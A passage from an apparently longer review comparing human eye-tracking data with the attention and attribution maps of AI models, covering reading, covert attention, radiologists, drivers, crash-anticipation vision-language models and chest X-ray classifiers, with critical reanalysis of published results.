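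A mismatch with human attention is most convincing when an experiment confirms it. In the digit test, a person could read the digit without looking at the coloured square, but for the network that had learned the colours, the most important pixel lay in that square in 93.7% of images. This identified the square as a possible shortcut. The network's accuracy collapsed when the colours were random, which confirmed that it depended on them.

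## What eye movements reveal about how people decide

Gaze is an incomplete record of how a person reaches a decision, and researchers can test this without involving an AI model. Studies of readers, radiologists and drivers have found many cases of people failing to take in what they looked at, or using information from places they hadn't looked.

### The eye-mind assumption

In 1980, the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter proposed a theory of reading with two assumptions. The eye-mind assumption is that readers process only the word they are looking at. The immediacy assumption is that they do all the processing they can on that word before moving on. If both are true, the time readers spend looking at a word is the time they need to process it.

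The theory drew on recordings of 14 students reading short science articles from *Newsweek* and *Time*. The students looked longer at long or rare words and at important parts of the text, such as definitions. In *Real Reading Behavior*, Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter describe a computer model based on these findings. The model moves to the next word only when it has finished with the current one. The researchers had to add a special rule for words such as "the", "of" and "and", because readers sometimes skipped them.

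Word skipping complicates the eye-mind assumption. Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982), in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes*, point out that readers skip "the" more often than three-letter verbs, so they must learn something about a word before their eyes reach it.

Kliegl and colleagues also questioned the theory's most impressive result, that properties of the words and their positions accounted for 72% of the variance in looking time, averaged over the 14 readers. Long words attract more looking time even without reading. In a simulation that placed fixations on a text partly at random, long words were more likely to receive one fixation, and more likely to receive two. The correlation between word length and looking time was 0.47 when averaged over two simulated readers and 0.77 over eight, so averaging made the relationship look stronger even though no comprehension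 was involved.

In the opposite failure, a reader reaches the end of a page with no idea what it was about. Schad notes in a dissertation on this "mindless reading" that the eyes still move across the text while the reader is thinking about something else.

### Attention without eye movements

People can also attend to a place without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. Michael Posner developed the standard way to measure it. In the version Posner (2014) describes, a person looks at a mark in the centre of a screen, with a box on either side. One box changes in brightness, an asterisk appears, and the person presses a key when they see it. Other versions cue the person with an arrow. *Visual attention*, a review of the field, describes one in which the arrow points to the correct side 80% of the time. People respond faster when the target appears where the arrow pointed.

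Posner, Cohen and Rafal, in *Neural Systems Control of Spatial Orienting*, infer covert shifts of attention from differences in performance between a cued place and other places. People respond faster and detect fainter signals at the cued place, and their brains respond there with stronger electrical activity. Shulman, Remington and McLean, in *Moving attention through visual space*, found that attention shifts within about half a second of the cue while the eyes stay still. Performance improved at a spot between the centre and the target before it improved at the target, as if attention had travelled across the gap.

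A gaze map from one of these experiments would show a single blob at the central mark, whichever side the person was attending to. In everyday viewing, gaze tracks attention better because people usually shift their attention to a place just before they look at it. These experiments used simple flashes and symbols as targets, so they don't establish how much people rely on covert attention when they diagnose a disease or cross a junction.

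### Inferring the task from gaze

Where people look depends on what they want to find out. The Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus showed this with a painting by Ilya Repin, in which a political exile returns unexpectedly to his family. Yarbus recorded one viewer's eye movements under seven instructions, such as estimating the people's ages or remembering their clothes, and the eyes followed very different paths. His book appeared in English in 1967, and many researchers took it to mean that gaze can reveal a person's thoughts.

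One way to test this is to infer people's instructions from their gaze. This should be easier than inferring how they reached an answer, since it only requires identifying the question they were trying to answer.

In 2012, Greene, Liu and Wolfe reported that they could not tell from people's eye movements which task they were doing. People viewed photographs for ten seconds each, with one of four tasks: memorise the picture, judge which decade it came from, judge the wealth of the people in it, or answer another question about those people. The researchers gave a computer program summary measures of the eye movements, such as the number of fixations, their average length and the share of the picture they covered. The program could identify the picture and the viewer at above-chance levels, but it named the right task only 25.9% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Human judges who saw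 the eye movement paths also failed to identify the task.

In *Defending Yarbus*, Borji and Itti (2014) reanalysed these recordings with a different program and reached 34.1% accuracy. They also recorded 21 people viewing 15 scenes under Yarbus's seven instructions and identified the instruction 24.2% of the time, compared with 14.3% expected from guessing. Both results were statistically significant, but the program was still wrong most of the time.

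Haji-Abolhassani and Clark did better with the Greene recordings, reaching 59.6% accuracy with hidden Markov models, which treat each fixation as an imperfect sign of where the person's attention was. So the recordings contained information about the task, much of which the original summary measures had missed.

| Recordings | Information used | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks, Greene's photographs | Summary measures of fixations | 25.9% | 25% |
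| The same | Summary measures, first five fixations and fixation density | 34.1% | 25% |
| The same | Clusters of fixations, analysed as a sequence | 59.6% | 25% |
| Seven tasks, 15 scenes | Summary measures, first five fixations and fixation density | 24.2% | 14.3% |
| Seven tasks, Repin's painting | Share of viewing time on seven regions | 51.7% | 14.3% |

The last row comes from *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, in which Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026) repeated Yarbus's experiment with 144 people. Viewers judging how long the visitor had been away spent more than half their time looking at him. Those estimating ages almost entirely ignored the furniture.

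That accuracy may not carry over to other pictures, because the program learned how viewers given each instruction divide their attention among the people and furniture in this painting. Everyone also did the seven tasks in the same order, so some differences between tasks could come from growing familiarity with the picture.

The program often confused the task of remembering clothes with that of estimating ages, because viewers look at the people in the painting for both. Two viewers could therefore produce closely matching gaze maps even if one was judging ages from faces and the other was memorising clothes.

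The timing of eye movements might help distinguish some tasks that look alike on a gaze map. Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data*, recorded students' eye movements as they searched scenes for a small letter, memorised the scenes or rated how pleasant the scenes were. A neural network identified the task more accurately from the moment-by-moment recordings than from pictures of the same eye movements. Gaze maps leave out this timing, so they probably contain less information about the viewer's task than the original recordings.

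### Radiologists who look but do not see

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules, small round growths, in CT scans of the lungs. A CT scan is a stack of images that the radiologist scrolls through. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

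When people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is on something else, psychologists call it inattentional blindness. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five studies of it in radiology. In some, the unexpected object was medically important, such as a large breast mass.

Expertise does not prevent inattentional blindness and may increase it. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in fingerprints that people were trying to match. Professional analysts missed a large gorilla more often than novices did. Robson and Tangen think this probably reflects skill, since experts learn to filter out information that doesn't help with the task.

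The same could be said of the radiologists, whose job was to find nodules. Missing the gorilla does not show that they judged the lungs badly, only that people can fixate on something and not report it. A gaze map for the 12 who looked at the gorilla would have marked an object that they never knowingly saw.

Missed nodules are a fairer test because radiologists are trying to find them. Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine used eye tracking to divide such misses into three types:

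| Type of error | What the eyes did | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Never came close to the nodule | 30% |
| Recognition | Passed over it too briefly to recognise it | 25% |
| Decision | Stayed on it long enough to recognise it, but the radiologist did not report it | 45% |

In a 1978 experiment on chest X-rays by Kundel, Nodine and Carmody, radiologists had looked at 70% of the nodules they missed. A gaze map could therefore be bright over a nodule whether the radiologist found it or decided that the lung was healthy.

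Eye movements distinguish recognition errors from decision errors less reliably than they distinguish looking from not looking. Kundel and Nodine separated the two kinds of error by how long the eyes stayed near the nodule. This relies on an assumption close to the eye-mind assumption, that a long look means the radiologist was considering what was there. A radiologist might also look at the spot for a long time because a rib crosses it.

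### Judging a mammogram at a glance

Radiologists can also learn something from an image before they have had time to search it. Evans and colleagues (2016) showed radiologists mammograms, X-rays of the breast, for half a second, which is long enough for only one or two fixations. The radiologists could tell normal from abnormal mammograms better than chance, but when asked to mark where the abnormality was, they did no better than guessing.

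Their sensitivity, written $d'$, was about 1. This is the distance between the average impression that abnormal and normal images make, measured in standard deviations. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, it converts to the AUC used for attention maps:

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.76$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Given one normal and one abnormal mammogram, a radiologist with this sensitivity would pick the abnormal one about 76% of the time.

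The radiologists did better than chance even when they saw only the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, where there was no lesion to look at. Evans and colleagues suggest that experts learn to detect a signal of abnormality spread widely through the breast tissue.

An AUC of 0.76 leaves too many errors for a half-second look to serve as a diagnosis, and radiologists normally go on to search the image in detail. But the first impression may affect how suspicious they are during that search, and it wouldn't correspond to any particular spot on a gaze map. If an AI model used the same widespread signal, its attribution map might look nothing like a radiologist's gaze map, even though the two shared part of their decision process.

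### Drivers

Drivers sometimes pull out in front of a motorcycle after looking straight towards it. Road safety researchers call these looked-but-failed-to-see errors. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) report in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* that these errors cause many accidents, particularly at T-junctions. Motorcycles are small and blend easily into a background of road markings, signposts and trees.

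Failing to look is also a serious problem. Wee, Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Driver gaze behaviour when monitoring for road hazards*, asked 20 licensed drivers to report where hazards appeared in 320 short dashcam videos. Sometimes the drivers also had to monitor something away from the road. This distraction made them miss more hazards, including ones they had looked at, but they had not looked at about two-thirds of the hazards they missed while distracted.

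People can recognise a road hazard very quickly. Benjamin Wolfe and colleagues (2020) showed people brief clips of road video and found that younger viewers needed about 220 milliseconds to detect a hazard. That is about the length of one fixation, so these viewers could not have searched the scene first. Older viewers needed about 400 milliseconds. Both groups needed longer to choose which way to steer to avoid the hazard.

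In *Measuring Driver Perception*, Stapel, El Hassnaoui and Happee (2020) measured how well gaze predicts what drivers notice on real roads. They had 13 drivers make 91 left turns at busy junctions in Delft, the Netherlands, while cameras tracked the driver's eyes and the surrounding traffic. About a minute after each turn, the driver tried to pick out the cars, cyclists and pedestrians they had just encountered from photographs that included decoys.

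Drivers' gaze was a good guide to which road users were relevant to the turn. A statistical model using only gaze separated relevant from irrelevant ones with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But gaze barely helped predict which road users the driver would recognise. The model was 72.8% accurate, while always answering "not recognised" would have been 70.7% accurate. Drivers recognised 35% of the road users they had looked at directly and 24% of those they had not. They recognised 18% of those that had never come within ten degrees of their gaze, while choosing only 7% of the decoys.

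This relationship is surely weak partly because the drivers forgot some of what they saw, since they took the test after parking. They may also have glanced at some road users before the car's cameras detected them. The test is therefore better evidence of a weak link between gaze and memory than of one between gaze and perception.

In *Visual Sampling Behavior Does not Explain Risk Perception* (2025), Lorenz, Hilbert and colleagues asked 27 people to watch dashcam videos and continuously rate how risky the situation was. They trained a machine learning model to predict the ratings from the videos and the viewers' gaze, then used SHAP to find out what its predictions depended on. The closeness of objects and the number of cars mattered most. In critical situations, people tended to look at similar objects but still gave considerably different ratings, and gaze was a weak predictor of those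 ratings.

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that perceived risk depends primarily on cognitive processes. But some of the differences could arise because people attended to different things without looking directly at them, or because two people who felt equally worried used the rating scale differently. The viewers also had no car to control, which could change where they looked and how much risk they felt.

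Even so, the result is a human counterpart to the AND and OR rules, because two people can look at the same objects and disagree about the danger.

### What gaze does establish

An eye tracker records what a person looked at, for how long and in what order. This is enough to test claims about how people search. For example, if a driver says they checked the mirror before changing lanes, the recording can show that they never looked at it.

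Gaze also differs with experience. Kotseruba and Tsotsos report that new drivers have disproportionately many crashes, partly because they have not yet learned where to look. Many studies since the 1970s have found differences between the eye movements of novice and experienced drivers, and researchers have used these findings to develop training in scanning the road. The differences show that experts gather information differently, but not how they use it. The results from Delft suggest that looking in the right places isn't enough to notice what is there.

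When comparing people with AI models, gaze data may be most useful for showing which fine details a person could not have used. Peripheral vision is good enough for staying in lane and noticing many hazards, but it loses detail and makes objects that are close together hard to tell apart. A driver looking at the road ahead can detect a group of pedestrians at the kerb and tell which way they are facing, but cannot identify them. Drivers can recognise some distinctively shaped road signs far from where they are looking, but easily confuse signs that differ only in their text or pictograms.

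Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray using a fine texture in a part of the lung that a radiologist's eyes never came near. If the eye tracking is accurate and further tests confirm that the classifier depends on that texture, the radiologist must have reached the diagnosis without it.

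## Comparisons with drivers

A model can match drivers' gaze without making any driving decisions. *Predicting Driver Attention in Critical Situations* (2017) describes a network that learned to predict where people look in driving videos. People found its maps nearly indistinguishable from real gaze maps. It marked pedestrians who were crossing the road but not those walking safely beside it. But the network produced only gaze maps and could not brake or warn of a crash, so it had no decision process that could resemble a driver's.

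More recent studies compare people with models that perform part of the driving task, and it matters which part. Suppose a cyclist is approaching a parked car whose door is starting to open. An object detector only has to find the cyclist. A system that anticipates crashes has to judge whether the cyclist will swerve, which depends on the door, the gap and everyone's speed. A system that steers has to decide when and how far to move over. All three could produce an attribution map that is brightest over the cyclist, as a driver's gaze map would be, even though a system that can find the cyclist might still fail at the other two tasks.

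### Detecting vehicles and people

The best case for matching human attention comes from object detection. In *Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared people with Yolo-v5s, a small object detector from 2020 that draws a labelled box around each object it finds. People who concentrated their gaze performed better than those who explored the scene more widely, and the detector's attention was more like that of the focused viewers. The detector found vehicles as well as human experts did, even when the vehicles were partly hidden or hard to make out. It was much worse than humans at finding people, and its attention was also less human-like on that task. Overall, closer agreement with human attention went with better detection, so Yang and colleagues suggested using human attention to guide AI design.

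Such a link is almost unavoidable in detection, though, because the task is to locate an object. A detector that correctly locates a bus will usually depend on that part of the image, and a person who finds the bus will usually look at it. If the detector misses the bus, its map is likely to mark something else. Agreement and accuracy would then rise and fall together even if the person recognised the bus by its shape and the detector by its paint. Some images are also easier than others. A large car in full view attracts everyone's gaze and is hard for any detector to miss.

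Yang and colleagues attribute the low agreement on images of people to a human bias towards things that mattered in our evolution. That bias might explain why drivers look at pedestrians so readily. It less obviously explains why the detector fails to find them, which could have a simpler cause, such as their small size in the picture.

The same Hong Kong group then made attribution maps from successive layers of the detector, Yolo-v5s, and compared them with people's gaze during different tasks (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Demystify Deep-learning AI for Object Detection using Human Attention Data*). The detector's early layers, called the backbone, extract features from the image. Its later layers, the neck, combine features of different sizes before the network draws its boxes.

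In the first experiment, people viewed everyday photographs freely, searched them for a named kind of object, or explained why an object in a marked box deserved its label. The second experiment used driving scenes with partly hidden or degraded targets, and a version of the network that the researchers had trained on such scenes. All 79 of its participants had driving licences.

| Images | What people were doing | Correlation with backbone | Correlation with neck |
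|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Viewing freely | 0.208 | 0.192 |
| Everyday | Detecting objects | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Everyday | Explaining a label | 0.276 | 0.292 |
| Driving | Detecting vehicles | 0.456 | 0.459 |
| Driving | Detecting people | 0.392 | 0.406 |
| Driving | Explaining a vehicle | 0.521 | 0.579 |
| Driving | Explaining a person | 0.516 | 0.595 |

On everyday photographs, the neck matched human attention significantly better than the backbone did when people were detecting objects, while the backbone matched it slightly better when people were just looking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neck represents features that identify an object, and the backbone represents whatever stands out.

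The driving scenes support this less well. The two parts of the network differed significantly only in the explanation task, and hardly at all in the detection task, which is the one the network performs. The procedure probably contributed to the high correlations for explanation. A box showed people which object to explain, and the researchers compared people's gaze with an attribution map for that object alone. In the detection task, people had to search the whole scene.

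Zhang and colleagues also used only images on which the detector had succeeded, 86 of 160 for vehicles and 68 of 160 for people. This makes the comparison of layers cleaner, but the correlations cannot show whether agreement with human gaze predicts success. Resemblance to human gaze is also weak evidence of what a layer does. Changing the features in the detector's neck and seeing which detections fail would be a more direct test.

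### Anticipating a crash

A crash often depends on how several road users are moving relative to one another, so unlike a bus, it has no single location. Researchers were using gaze to compare how people and AI anticipate crashes before vision-language models were common. Li, Karim and Qin (2021), in *Who is Better at Anticipating Traffic Crashes, Human or Artificial Intelligence?*, set out to use gaze to benchmark crash-anticipation models against people.

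In *Seeing What Matters*, Ryu, Ju and Wallraven (2025) staged a crash in virtual reality. Seventy-one people drove towards a fork in the road, knowing that one branch led off a cliff. As they got close, trees suddenly blocked the safe branch, leaving them a split second to choose. Another 30 people watched short clips of the approach and predicted which way the driver would turn. Vision-language models and models that take only images made the same predictions.

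People did better than the models overall, but not in the final period before the event. They shifted their attention to important parts of the scene as the fork approached, while the models' attention stayed much the same. Both kinds of model became more accurate towards the end, yet their agreement with human attention fell to between low and zero.

This is the opposite of the pattern in the detection study. The models became more accurate while their attention became less like people's, so their accuracy did not come from human-like attention. But the people and the models all judged a single scenario with two possible answers. Close to the fork, the car's direction may reveal the answer, and a model could infer that direction from the road's position in the frame without using the trees.

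Ryu and Wallraven (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, then studied a wider range of traffic. They took 100 videos from an existing collection, half of which ended in an accident, and called the resulting dataset Attention-DADA. They discarded the last half second before the collision, or before the end of a safe video, because an imminent impact would be too obvious. They cut the preceding six seconds into five overlapping two-second clips.

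Thirty licensed drivers watched all 500 clips in random order while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. After each clip, they pressed a key to say whether an accident was about to happen. Five vision-language models answered the same question about the same clips, each with six differently worded prompts. Three were open models (InternVL-3, Qwen-2.5-VL and VideoLLaMA3), and two were closed models available only as a service (Gemini-2.5-Flash and o4-mini).

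The score is the macro F1. For each of the two answers, F1 combines precision (how often the answer is right when given) and recall (how many of the relevant clips receive it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for accident clips and safe clips. With equal numbers of each, tossing a coin gives about 0.5, and always answering "no accident" gives 0.33, the average of 0.67 for the safe clips and 0 for the accident clips.

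| Seconds before the event | 6.5–4.5 | 5.5–3.5 | 4.5–2.5 | 3.5–1.5 | 2.5–0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| o4-mini | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| InternVL-3 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

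In the earliest clips, people scored slightly below chance and below both closed models. They probably called most clips safe, since nearly all their later improvement came from the accident videos. Agreement among people also increased, with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, rising from 0.125 to 0.766. Agreement between a model's answers to different prompts stayed below 0.3 throughout, so rewording the question often changed the answer.

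People had an advantage because they did practice trials with feedback, while the models received only instructions. The models also date from around 2025, and Ryu and Wallraven chose the two closed ones partly for speed, so these scores are weak evidence of what the best current models can do.

### How the models' attention compared

Ryu and Wallraven could measure attention only in the open models, because attribution maps required access to the network's internal values. The two models that predicted accidents best therefore have no attention data. Ryu and Wallraven made the maps with Input × Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient, so a pixel whose value is zero gets a score of zero however much the model depends on it.

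These maps are sparse and speckled, so comparing them with smooth gaze maps pixel by pixel would be unreliable. Ryu and Wallraven instead divided every frame into seven kinds of object: vehicles, people, flat surfaces such as road, buildings and other constructions, traffic lights and signs, vegetation, and sky. They added up the attention on each kind, divided by its area, and ranked the seven. They then compared a model's ranking with the drivers' combined ranking using Kendall's tau:

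$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. Seven kinds make 21 pairs. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated ones average 0.

InternVL-3, the best of the open models, agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and the gap was about the same in all five time windows. Ranking kinds of object is also a lenient test, because a model that attends to the wrong car gets the same credit as one that attends to the car about to pull out.

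Agreement was highest when people's attention was stable. Ryu and Wallraven illustrate this with four videos. In the two where drivers kept the same priorities throughout, tau between InternVL-3 and people ranged from 0.62 to 0.95. In the other two, drivers turned their attention to new features such as an overpass or a sign above the road, and agreement dropped.

Ryu and Wallraven conclude that models can replicate human attention when it follows predictable patterns. A less flattering explanation is that the model has roughly one ranking, say vehicles first and sky last, and scores well whenever people happen to share it. The model would then resemble the central blob that matches human gaze on any photograph. The static attention in the virtual-reality study also suggests this explanation. But Ryu and Wallraven chose the four videos for their especially high or low agreement, so it is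 hard to say how general the pattern is.

Results from still images may not carry over to driving. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that vision-language models not trained on gaze data could predict where people look when searching a still scene, even when the target object was absent. It suggests that such models could help automated vehicles check places where hazards may appear, but that this needs validation on moving images. Attention-DADA is closer to that test, and the older models in it did not do well.

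### Whether agreement went with accuracy

If human-like attention helps a model anticipate accidents, its attention should match people's more closely on the clips it judges correctly. Ryu and Wallraven checked this under six conditions, running the model in three ways on both accident and safe videos. They asked the plain question, told the model in the prompt what to attend to (for example, vehicles), or altered the video to favour the places where people had looked. They describe this alteration both as strengthening those places and as blurring the rest.

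Higher agreement accompanied higher accuracy in only one condition, safe videos with a guiding prompt. In that condition, tau averaged 0.481 for high-accuracy clips and 0.355 for low-accuracy clips. If all seven kinds of object are in view, these values correspond to ordering about 15.6 and 14.2 of the 21 pairs as people do. None of the three conditions with accident videos showed a significant relationship.

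Even the one positive result is weak evidence. With six independent tests, there is about a 6% chance that at least one would reach the reported significance level (p < 0.01) by chance. The 250 safe clips also come from 50 videos and overlap in time, so they provide less evidence than 250 independent clips would.

The null results for accidents are not very informative either. InternVL-3 scored between 0.43 and 0.56 without guidance, which is close to chance. If many of its correct answers were lucky, there is no reason to expect them to correlate with any particular pattern of attention. A model that anticipates accidents well would be a much better test.

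Guiding prompts improved the models' predictions by about 7%, and altering the video improved them by about 4% for the open models and less than 1% for the closed ones. Neither seemed to change how closely InternVL-3's measured attention matched people's. This suggests that the prompts helped without making its attention more human, unless the attribution maps were too crude to show the change.

Ryu and Wallraven take their findings to mean that people and vision-language models process potential accidents by fundamentally different mechanisms. The models' behaviour supports this interpretation at least as well as their attention does. People improved greatly as evidence accumulated while the models barely did, which would be strange if both used the evidence in the same way.

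### Location and meaning

Drivers fixate on things for different reasons at different moments, and a map of all their fixations mixes these reasons together. A team at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research tried to separate them in *Human and algorithmic visual attention in driving tasks*, published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in February 2026. According to the Chinese news site Huanqiu (2026), expert and novice drivers detected hazards, spotted anomalies and judged what actions a scene allowed. The researchers used the drivers' eye movements to divide each person's viewing into three phases.

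OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI services, describes the phases in *From Vision to Action*, its summary of the study. During scanning, drivers take in the gist of the scene and decide where to look. During examining, they study the features that matter for the task and work out what those features mean. During re-evaluating, they compare objects before settling on an answer.

Huanqiu reports that the team mainly concluded that people and algorithms differ in how they understand a scene rather than in where they direct their attention. People use their knowledge to prioritize some features because of what they mean, and algorithms have trouble learning to do this on their own.

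The researchers also fed predicted human attention from each phase into existing driving models, including UniAD and VAD, which plan a car's path from camera images. In OwnYourAI's figures, "error" is how far the planned path was from the human driver's, and "collisions" is how often the planned path would have hit something.

| Human attention added | UniAD error | UniAD collisions | VAD error | VAD collisions |
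|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 m | 0.29% | 0.72 m | 0.22% |
| Scanning | 0.88 m | 0.36% | 0.71 m | 0.23% |
| Examining | 0.82 m | 0.26% | 0.62 m | 0.19% |
| Re-evaluating | 0.92 m | 0.30% | 0.73 m | 0.27% |

Only attention from the examining phase improved both measures for both planners. Attention from the scanning phase brought UniAD's path slightly closer to the human one but raised its collision rate. The benefit also depended on the task. Attention from the examining phase substantially improved a model that writes descriptions of objects in a scene, but it did not improve DriveLM, a vision-language model that answers questions about driving.

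These results don't quite show that the difference between human and model attention lies in meaning instead of location. Any gain in the planners' performance came from learning where people look while examining a scene, since the maps didn't record what people thought about it. Human and model attention also correlated least in the examining phase, so the locations did differ, and they differed most in the phase when human attention was most useful.

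It is safer to conclude that some human fixations matter much more than others. A model could score well on overall agreement by matching the scanning phase, when people are mostly orienting themselves, and still miss the places they examine in order to decide. However, the collision rates are too small and too close together to be strong evidence.

### Steering

A driver's actions change what they see next, and their intentions change where they look. A driver about to change lanes checks a mirror that a driver going straight may ignore. Driving also combines several sub-tasks whose demands can conflict, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos noted in their 2021 review.

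In *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024) point out that most models of drivers' gaze learn only how gaze relates to the video, without considering what the driver is doing. They blame a lack of public data that record both gaze and the driver's task. Public benchmarks measure only the overall fit to human gaze, so a model can score well without capturing any effect of the task.

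Drivers' gaze is very regular, which makes it easier for a model to match. *Predicting the Driver's Focus of Attention* (2017) found that drivers mostly look near the road's vanishing point, where its edges seem to meet in the distance. A model that always marks this spot will match drivers' gaze for long stretches of ordinary road, but it won't mark a child stepping off the kerb.

Much of the human data comes from people who weren't driving. For one widely used dataset, 45 people watched recorded videos and imagined themselves at the wheel, and *Unsupervised Self-Driving Attention Prediction via Uncertainty Mining and Knowledge Embedding* (2023) argues that this cannot fully reproduce real driving conditions. Still, the gaze-predicting network from 2017 learned from viewers in a laboratory and predicted the gaze of people driving real cars, although those drives were routine, which is when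 gaze is easiest to predict.

A proper test of steering would record what people look at and how they drive. *Visuomotor coordination on the road* analyses such recordings from people who used a real steering wheel and pedals to drive through a virtual landscape, where they met ten critical hazards. Researchers could have a model drive the same route, then move or remove one hazard and see whether the person and the model changed course in the same way.

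## Comparisons with radiologists

People and models are easier to compare at reading chest X-rays than at driving, because a radiologist and a classifier can work from the same still image and give the same kind of answer, a list of abnormalities. Several radiologists can also read the same X-ray independently, which shows how much gaze varies among experts. But chests look so alike on X-rays that a map can match a radiologist's gaze very well without containing any information about disease.

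### How well an outline of the lungs matches gaze

The clearest example is the 2021 study by Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues, who used 91 X-rays that all five REFLACX radiologists had read. They trained two kinds of convolutional network on other patients' X-rays to assign 14 labels. One kind was standard, and the other had attention gates, which multiply each location in the network's feature grids by a learned weight so that some parts of the image count for more. They made Grad-CAM maps from both kinds and also used the gates' weights directly as maps.

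They then averaged the gaze of four radiologists and measured how well each map matched that average, repeating this for every combination of four. The fifth radiologist's gaze provided the human ceiling. They set a floor by using software to find the lungs and drawing one outline around both, including the heart between them. Every point inside the outline has the same value, and the outline would look much the same whether the patient was healthy or severely ill.

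| Map | Correlation | Corrected correlation | AUC | Corrected AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another radiologist's gaze | 0.632 | 0.028 | 0.790 | 0.558 |
| Outline of the lungs | 0.637 | −0.187 | 0.735 | 0.505 |
| Grad-CAM, standard network | 0.437 | −0.067 | 0.696 | 0.522 |
| Grad-CAM, network with gates | 0.343 | 0.029 | 0.678 | 0.529 |
| Better of the two gate maps | 0.359 | −0.007 | 0.684 | 0.522 |

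The corrected columns remove centre bias, by subtracting each map's correlation with radiologists' average gaze and by using shuffled AUC.

On plain correlation, the outline matches radiologists' gaze as well as another radiologist does, so someone who saw only the correlation of 0.637 might think the map came from a system with real expertise. On both uncorrected scores, the networks' maps do worse than the outline. After correction, the outline ranks last, and the network with gates equals the radiologists on one of the two scores.

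The correction also changes which network's maps are closer to radiologists' gaze, from the standard network to the one with gates. But the network with gates was no better at finding disease. Its average AUC for detecting the 14 labels was 0.769, about the same as the standard network's 0.774.

### Why the tie means so little

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that, when they control for centre bias, a network's map can match radiologists' gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does. They add that the networks' maps "excel" at marking the places that radiologists looked at more than usual on a particular X-ray. The first claim is true of the corrected correlation, but the second is too strong.

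The two correlation columns show how much the correction subtracted for each map's resemblance to average gaze:

- Another radiologist: 0.632 − 0.604 = 0.028
- Grad-CAM, network with gates: 0.343 − 0.314 = 0.029
- Outline of the lungs: 0.637 − 0.824 = −0.187

The radiologist and the network get similar scores for different reasons. The radiologist's map resembles both the colleagues' gaze on this X-ray and radiologists' gaze in general, while the network's map resembles each about half as much. The score is the first resemblance minus the second, so a map of random speckles, which would resemble neither, would score 0, nearly as high as a radiologist. The 95% confidence interval for the radiologists runs from 0.002 to 0.055, so on this measure their agreement with each other is barely distinguishable from noise.

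A tie between two scores near zero can't support a strong claim that the network does or doesn't look at X-rays as radiologists do. The five radiologists presumably used much the same medical knowledge, yet their agreement was also near zero. If a radiologist can score 0.028 against colleagues, a network's low score isn't evidence that it decides differently.

The corrected AUC separates radiologists from the network better because it does not penalise a map for being typical. A map that only reproduces the usual pattern scores about 0.5, as the outline did. The corrected correlation does penalise such a map. One identical to average gaze would have 1 subtracted from its score, so it could never score above zero. Radiologists tend to look in the same places as each other, so the correlation penalises them more than the network, whose map is less typical.

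On the corrected AUC, the radiologists score 0.558 and the best network map scores 0.529, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. Chance is 0.5, so the network's map beats chance by about half as much as the radiologists do. This comparison is the fairer summary of the study. The network's maps contained a little information about where radiologists look on a given X-ray, but less than another radiologist's gaze does.

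Even that may be a slight overstatement, because 0.529 is the best score among eight kinds of map. All three Grad-CAM maps from the standard network had negative corrected correlations.

Much of the agreement also depended on the X-ray showing an abnormality. On the 74 X-rays where most of the radiologists had marked at least one, the corrected AUC was 0.566 for the radiologists and 0.538 for the network with gates. On the 17 normal X-rays, the radiologists still agreed slightly, at 0.532, while the network's map scored 0.497, about chance. Seventeen images are too few to be sure, but the pattern makes sense. Radiologists have to search a healthy chest too, and may search it in similar ways, while a classifier's map has no abnormality to mark.

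### Whose gaze is in the data

Measuring agreement between radiologists is expensive because several of them must read the same X-rays. In *Creation and Validation of a Chest X-Ray Dataset with Eye-tracking*, Karargyris, Kashyap and Moradi (2020) released eye-tracking recordings for 1,083 X-rays, but all of them came from one radiologist. A dataset that Cardiff University announced in *Knowing where to look* (2025) has more than 100,000 eye movements from 13 radiologists, but covers fewer than 200 X-rays.

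*When Eye-Tracking Meets Machine Learning* (Moradizeyveh, Tabassum and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 studies that combined gaze with machine learning on medical images. About a third of them relied on a single expert. In one of these, Kim, Zhou and Lipton compared attribution maps from several chest X-ray classifiers with a radiologist's gaze to learn how far such maps can be trusted. With only one reader, the study could not measure how closely radiologists' gaze agrees, so a poor match might reflect only the ordinary differences between them. The lung-outline result also suggests that a good match in such a study would mean little without a baseline that ignores disease.

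### Searching an image and explaining a finding

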